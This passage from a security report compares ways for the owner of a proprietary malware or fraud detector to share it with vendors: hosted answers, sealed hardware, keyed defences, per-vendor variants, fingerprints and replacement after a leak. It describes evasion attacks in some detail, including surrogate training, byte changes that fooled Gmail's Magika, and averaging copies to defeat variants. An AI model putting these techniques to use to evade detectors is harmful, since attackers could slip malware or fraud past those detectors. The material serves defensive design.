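The researchers also argued that attackers would need a lot of effort to make such methods work and had much easier ways to avoid detection. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2019, because the attacks McFadden and colleagues tested in 2026 needed only a few queries per app.

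## Ways to share a detector while exposing less of it

Endgame gave outsiders a stand-in to study instead of a real product. The owner of a proprietary detector can also give a vendor less than the whole model. The table lists five ways to do this, starting with the one that exposes the least.

| What the vendor gets | What an intruder at the vendor gains | Can the owner withdraw it? | Main cost |
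|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from the owner's server | Queries, until the owner notices | Yes, except for answers already recorded | Running the server |
| Supervised inspection | The inspectors' notes | Future visits only | Staff time |
| A copy sealed in protected hardware | Local queries, and the weights if the hardware fails | Only if the device needs regular permission to run | Special hardware |
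| Its own variant of the detector | The weights of that variant | No, but the owner can retire the variant | Making and testing each variant |
| A plain copy | Everything needed to evade the detector | No | Little, until a leak |

Databricks Marketplace, an online shop for models, offers both ends of this range. Buyers can either download a model or send it queries, according to a study by Yang and colleagues of firms that sell access to models.

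### Answers from a hosted service

If the owner runs the detector and returns only its answers, a vendor can use it but cannot calculate gradients, alter the model or pass on a copy. An intruder with the vendor's password can do no more than the vendor could, although the recorded answers may be enough to train a surrogate. A surrogate of Proofpoint's spam detector was trained this way, using scores visible in email headers. The owner pays for the servers, and the vendor has to send its customers' data to the owner, which a bank may refuse to do.

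The owner can limit the damage with query caps, coarse answers, logging and revocation, but each also makes the detector harder to test. Suppose a malware detector catches 95% of malicious apps, and a tester measures that rate on a random sample. For each query cap, the table shows the tester's margin of error at 95% confidence and roughly how many apps an intruder could disguise with the same number of queries, at the rate McFadden and colleagues achieved (7.4 queries per app and 78.8% success).

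| Queries allowed | Tester's margin of error | Apps an intruder could disguise |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±6.0 points | 5 |
| 500 | ±1.9 points | 53 |
| 2,000 | ±1.0 point | 213 |
| 10,000 | ±0.4 points | 1,065 |

No cap in the table gives the tester a precise result and also stops the attacker. The owner can do better by allowing large batches with delayed answers and only a few immediate answers. A tester measuring accuracy can submit 2,000 files together and wait for the results, but an attacker needs each answer before choosing the next change. This arrangement would not suit a tester searching for weaknesses, who works step by step as an attacker does.

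Coarse answers have a similar drawback. A tester who sees only verdicts can count misses and false alarms at the current threshold but cannot work out what a different threshold would do. The owner could calculate that from the tester's batch and return a single figure, but the tester would have to trust the calculation. A firm that builds the detector into a product may also need more than a yes or no, for example to send borderline payments to a person. Three answers (allow, review and block) would be enough, but an attacker could then see when a change has moved a payment from "block" to "review".

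Logging helps the owner spot a stolen account, but it also gives the owner a copy of every file the tester submits. If the owner trains on those files, the detector will do better in the next test without necessarily improving on anything else. Testers can guard against this by holding some files back for later rounds.

Revoking access stops new queries immediately, but a surrogate already trained on the detector's answers will keep working, possibly for a long time, as the copied antivirus products did. Revoking access also prevents an honest tester from checking whether the owner's repair worked.

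Leibowicz and colleagues suggest offering detectors of different quality. A few trusted organisations would have the best one, while non-profit groups would get a weaker version with limited, monitored queries. These groups would pass potentially harmful material to organisations with better detectors. They would also vet their own users, and could lose access if they vetted them badly. Leibowicz and colleagues warn that people in poorer countries could be left with little access if nobody pays for groups to do the vetting. Testing the weaker version would also reveal little about the best one.

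### Supervised inspection

An inspector who works at the owner's site can read the code and use the weights to run attacks, then leave with only the notes the owner has approved. An intruder who later breaks into the inspector's firm could steal those notes but not the model. The inspector will still remember what they saw, even if the owner cancels future visits.

Nobody can memorise millions of weights, but some weaknesses are easy to remember, such as the video-game text that got malicious files past Cylance's antivirus product. Supervision therefore protects a detector better when its weaknesses are complicated.

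Inspection is slow, and the owner has to provide staff, machines and a room. Short visits can produce poor evidence, as METR and Redwood found at OpenAI. The owner should also tell important customers about an inspection, which HPE failed to do when it did not tell the Pentagon about the ArcSight review.

### A copy sealed in hardware or encryption

If a vendor needs the detector on its own premises, the owner can supply a copy that the vendor can run but not inspect. One way is to use a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor designed to hide a program's data even from whoever controls the machine. Another is to build the model into a custom chip. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) discusses both as ways to give buyers answers without revealing the weights.

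Sealing a model inside a device hides its weights, but the vendor or an intruder can still study its behaviour by querying it, and the owner learns of this only if the device reports back. The device can limit the number of queries, but Zhang and colleagues assume that a buyer could still make about a million. That is fewer than the estimated 6.7 million used to copy one antivirus product, but far more than an attacker needs to disguise a single file. The owner could keep the ability to withdraw access by requiring daily authorisation for the device to run, though a vendor might object that a network failure could then shut the detector down.

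The hardware can also fail to keep the weights secret. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022) note in *Post-breach Recovery* that attackers can steal models through side channels, which are indirect signs of what a processor is doing, such as patterns in its memory use. If every vendor has the same sealed model, one extraction exposes all of them.

Ordinary encryption protects a model in storage and on its way to the vendor, but a computer has to decrypt the weights to use them. Functional encryption could in principle let the vendor run the detector while its weights stay encrypted. Zhang and colleagues wrote that no efficient version existed yet, although recent theoretical advances might lead to one.

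A more practical idea is locking, in which the owner changes the weights so that the model works properly only with a secret key. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) proposes a lock, ADALOC, meant to withstand a thief who has all the locked weights, knows the architecture and can retrain the model on a limited amount of similar data. It also tries to solve the problem that even a small update to a model can invalidate an earlier lock. But a lock helps only if the thief gets the weights without the key. A hosting firm needs both to run the detector, so an intruder there might take both.

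### Keyed and randomised detectors

A keyed detector is an attempt to give a model the replaceable secret that Kerckhoffs's principle calls for. The owner can publish the method and even the weights, as long as a separate key stays secret. In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) divided each image into small blocks, scrambled each block using the key, and trained a classifier on the scrambled images. The classifier worked well only on images scrambled with the same key.

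In AprilPyone and Kiya's first tests, on the CIFAR-10 collection of small pictures, a version of the defence that encrypted some of the pixel values classified 92.30% of ordinary images correctly and 91.48% of images altered by a standard attack. A simpler version, which only shuffled the pixels within each block, classified 91.84% of ordinary images correctly, and none of six attacks succeeded against it more than 5% of the time. They also tried attacks designed for their defence, such as guessing the key and training a surrogate model with a different key.

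Two years later, Rusu, Calian and colleagues at DeepMind broke the shuffling version in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (2022). They assumed that the attacker had the weights and the training data but not the key. They trained a small substitute for the secret shuffling step until the classifier gave the right answers for ordinary images, then calculated gradients through the substitute. The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy from 96.98% to 0%. The attack did not involve recovering the key, so a longer key would not have helped. They did not test the encrypted version, but they designed the attack to work on other keyed defences too.

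They also built a keyed defence called LINAC. For each image, LINAC trains a tiny neural network to reproduce the picture, starting from random numbers that the key determines. The classifier takes the network's internal values as input instead of the pixels. Guessing the key at random failed across 100,000 tries, with the classifier's accuracy averaging about 30% and never exceeding 57%, compared with 93% for the correct key.

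LINAC looked weaker as the attacks improved. When the attacks used an ordinary classifier as the surrogate, LINAC still classified 82% of altered images correctly. Combining attacks from 23 surrogates reduced this to 37%, and the substitute method reduced it to 35%. That is much better than 0%, but an owner who stopped after the first test would have overestimated the protection. Rusu and colleagues do not claim that the classifier is robust. LINAC also needs a lot of computation, because preparing each small picture takes as much as running a large image classifier.

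*The Taboo Trap* (Shumailov et al., 2019) used a key to detect attacks rather than to disguise the input. The network is trained to keep some of its internal values within certain ranges on ordinary inputs, and an input that pushes a value outside its range sets off an alarm. The key determines which values and ranges the detector watches, so a company could use different keys in different products. In tests of three keys on a small model that reads handwritten digits, the alarm caught 94% to 98% of examples from a quick one-step attack, but only 1% to 12% from an attack that refined its changes step by step. The detector needed almost no extra computation, and its developers intended it only for attacks that take little computation.

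Keys for these defences are harder to replace than cipher keys because the owner has to retrain the model each time. The defences also suit auditors, who can study the weights without the key, better than hosting firms, which need the key unless the owner prepares every input first. The owner could do this with pixel shuffling, which takes little computation, but the attack that broke that defence was designed for an outsider who has the weights but not the key, as the hosting firm would.

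A randomised detector makes a new secret choice for every input, such as which parts of a file to examine. An attacker with the weights can still simulate many random choices and look for a change that works on most of them. AprilPyone and Kiya describe this kind of averaging over random choices as effective against randomised defences in general. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) considered randomisation and other standard defences for a model used by Gmail and found none that greatly reduced attackers' success.

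### A different variant for each vendor

The Gmail model, Magika, identifies a file's type so that Gmail can send the file to the right malware scanner. Magika doesn't detect malware itself, but fooling it can send a malicious file to the wrong scanner. Google had published the same weights it was using in Gmail. With them, Nasr and colleagues could make Magika misidentify 90% of files by changing 13 bytes or fewer, without breaking the files. They also sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to their own second account.

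An owner can give outsiders a variant of the model instead of the one in use. The simplest way to make one is to retrain the model from a different random starting point. Nasr and colleagues found that attackers who had only such a variant could fool the model in use 35% of the time by changing 10 bytes, compared with 90% when they had its exact weights. But attackers could train several variants of their own and look for changes that fooled all of them. With enough variants, they did almost as well as with the exact weights.

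Results from other studies differ on how well separate training works. All three studies in the table tested whether attacks made on one model also worked against another model with the same task and similar training.

| Study | Success on the model the attacker had | Success on the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, small image classifiers | 96% to 99% | 5% to 27% |
| Nasr and colleagues, Magika | 90% | 35% with one surrogate, more with several |
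| Shan and colleagues, image classifiers | 97.2% | 86.6% |

The kind of attack probably explains much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues used attacks that search for the smallest change that fools the attacker's own copy. Such a change only just crosses that copy's decision boundary, so it can fail against a copy with a slightly different boundary. An attacker who expects to meet a different copy has good reason to make a larger change. Shan and colleagues attacked models that had been trained to differ, with different sets of unrelated images mixed into their training data, and most attacks still carried over. An owner therefore should not assume that an attack that fools one separately trained variant will fail against the others.

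Training each variant also takes time. A small image classifier took about an hour in tests by Zhang and colleagues, and larger models take much longer. The researchers therefore tried changing a finished model without retraining it. Their best method adds a component that draws an attacker's search towards false weak spots, which are in different places in each copy. Attacks on one copy worked on another only 0.5% to 9% of the time. The component took up 2 kilobytes and added 0.4 milliseconds to an answer that normally took 3.5 milliseconds. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 96.3% to 94.5%.

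Another method, which mixes each category's score with that of another category, takes fewer resources but is poorly suited to detectors. The owner makes each new copy by changing which categories' scores are mixed. Ten categories can be arranged in about 3.6 million ways (10!), but a detector has only two, harmful and harmless, so only two copies are possible. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding dummy categories to make more copies possible.

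These results assume that vendors can query their copies but cannot inspect their weights. The best method adds a separate component to an original model that all the copies share. A vendor with the weights could probably find the component, remove it and attack the original model, so the method is safer on a hosted service or sealed hardware than in a plain file.

Vendors could also combine their copies, or an intruder could break into several vendors and do the same. Attacking the average of many copies tends to cancel out their differences and leave the weaknesses they share. Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023), in *Adaptive Attractors*, found that the success rate of attacks on the earlier method rose steadily as more copies were combined. They then gave the added component more influence on inputs close to the decision boundary, where attacks had most often reached the original model. With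 this change, the success rate levelled off at about 15% as attackers combined more copies.

Even a perfect set of variants protects only some users if one vendor's variant leaks. The other vendors' customers are safer than they would be with identical copies, but the leaking vendor's customers are still using the model the attacker has.

### Fingerprints

Fingerprints help an owner find out who leaked a copy. The owner puts a small, distinctive mark in each vendor's model and records which vendor received it. If a copy turns up online, the owner can look for the mark. Zhang and colleagues also propose identifying a copy from the attacks made with it. Their method puts the false weak spots in different places in each copy, so an adversarial example should carry traces of the copy used to make it. They did not test this idea, but *Adaptive Attractors* describes later work that built a tracing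 system based on a similar idea.

A fingerprint may discourage a vendor from leaking its copy of the detector, and it helps the owner decide which copy to replace first, but it doesn't stop evasive files from getting through. It identifies the vendor whose copy leaked but not the person who took it, so a vendor whose copy was stolen may look the same as a dishonest one. People who combine several copies may also be able to blur the fingerprints, as they can with watermarks in pictures.

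Microsoft partly traced its 2012 leak from the contents of the published attack code, and a distinctive mark in each partner's version would have narrowed the search further. With hosted access, the owner can get some of the same information from account logs.

### A plain copy, and replacing it after a leak

A vendor with a plain copy of the detector can do everything the owner can, including run it offline, study it and change it. Sending a copy costs almost nothing, which may be why owners choose this option. An intruder who steals the copy can do the same things as the vendor, and neither a contract nor a fingerprint can recover the file. Chrome's phishing filter, Cylance's antivirus product and Apple's NeuralHash all failed after people reverse-engineered copies of them, although those people were researchers rather than intruders.

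After a leak, the owner's main remedy is to replace the model. Suppose an owner needs 60 days to discover the leak, 10 to train and test a new version, and 20 to get every vendor to install it. Attackers can use the stolen copy against the current detector for those 90 days. Training a spare version in advance and storing it somewhere else would save up to 10 days, and running the detector on the owner's own server could save most of the 20 days spent on installation. Discovering the leak sooner could save more than both combined, because discovery takes 60 of the 90 days.

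New training data can take far longer to collect. Shan and colleagues cite a set of 10,015 skin lesion images that took 20 years to assemble. Fraud data arrive faster, but the owner still has to wait for new frauds to happen and for customers to report them. Most owners would therefore retrain on much of the old data, which can leave many of the old attacks working.

Shan and colleagues designed a system called Neo to protect a new model after older versions leak. An attacker who has only a leaked model finds changes to an input that work especially well against that model. Neo runs each input through both the leaked and new models and measures how closely each model's output matches the new model's answer. Both match about equally well for ordinary inputs, but the leaked model usually matches much better for an attack. Neo blocks an input if the difference is too large. The owner sets the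 limit using harmless inputs, and a stricter limit blocks more attacks but also more honest users.

With Neo's filter, the owner could replace a leaked model 7 to 10 times before attackers succeeded more than 20% of the time. Attacks designed to get around the filter usually reduced the number of replacements by less than one. Without Neo, existing methods for training models that fail on different inputs could not reliably protect against even one leak.

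Neo needs more computation after each leak. After seven leaks, it has to run every input through eight models. The owner also has to know that a leak has happened, because Neo can only look for signs of models known to be stolen. The tests used image classifiers, and the attackers had a tenth of the training data and only limited queries to the new version. Defense would be much harder if a vendor received every new version, because an attacker might then get the current model along with the old ones.

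Google replaced the version of Magika in Gmail after Nasr and colleagues reported their attack. According to their tests, even an attacker with large resources would have to change 50 bytes to fool the new version 20% of the time. The researchers wanted to ensure that Magika was no longer the easiest part of Gmail's defences to attack.

### Three vendors for one fraud detector

Suppose three vendors need access to a company's detector, which scores card payments for fraud. An integrator wants to build it into shops' checkout software, a hosting firm will run it for several banks, and an auditor has to find out which frauds it misses. None of them needs a plain copy of the model file to do its job.

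| Vendor | What it has to do | What the owner could provide |
|---|---|---|
| Integrator | Act on each payment quickly | Allow, review or block, from the owner's server |
| Hosting firm | Keep the detector running | A sealed copy of a separate variant |
| Auditor | Find missed frauds and their causes | Scores for large batches, then a supervised session with the weights |

The integrator needs to know which details of a payment to send, such as the amount and the delivery address, but not how the detector combines them. To check whether the detector's answers reveal too much, the owner can hire two teams of testers. Each team tries to get 100 known kinds of fraud past a test copy of the detector, one team as ordinary shoppers and the other with the integrator's account. If the shoppers succeed with 20 and the account holders with 24, access to the account helps little with evasion. If the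 account holders succeed with 60, the owner should give fewer immediate answers or show the account a single result for both "review" and "block".

The owner also needs to test whether its server responds fast enough. If checkout software must decide within a fifth of a second and the server often takes longer, the integrator can't rely on hosted answers. The next option would be a sealed copy in the integrator's data centre. Putting a copy in the software that every shop installs would expose the detector much more, because anyone with the software could try to reverse-engineer it.

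The hosting firm has to run the whole model, but its staff don't need to read the weights. Sealed hardware can keep the weights hidden from them, and giving the firm a separate variant of the model can limit the damage to other customers if the weights leak anyway. To test the variant, the owner gives its weights to a team of attackers and measures how often their altered payments also fool the version that other customers use. A success rate of 10% would suggest that the variant is worth its cost. At 85%, the owner should assume that a leak from the hosting firm would expose all customers, and should instead spend the money on detecting leaks and replacing models faster.

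The variant cannot protect the banks that use the hosting firm, so the owner should also practice responding to a leak by treating the firm's copy as stolen and timing how long it takes to put a spare version into service. If the owner has decided it can tolerate two days of exposure but the switch takes three weeks, it has given the firm more than it can safely replace.

The auditor may not need the weights. The owner can test this by making a copy of the detector with 20 deliberate blind spots, for instance by removing certain kinds of fraud from its training data. The auditor first searches for the blind spots using only queries and scores. If the auditor finds 18, a session with the weights would add little. If the auditor finds 6, then 17 after a day with the weights, queries alone are not enough, and the owner should allow supervised sessions on the real detector. Deliberate blind spots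 may be easier to find than natural ones, so finding most of them with queries is weaker evidence than missing most of them. If the auditor finds payments that evade the real detector, those payments should stay on the owner's machines until the owner has fixed the weakness.
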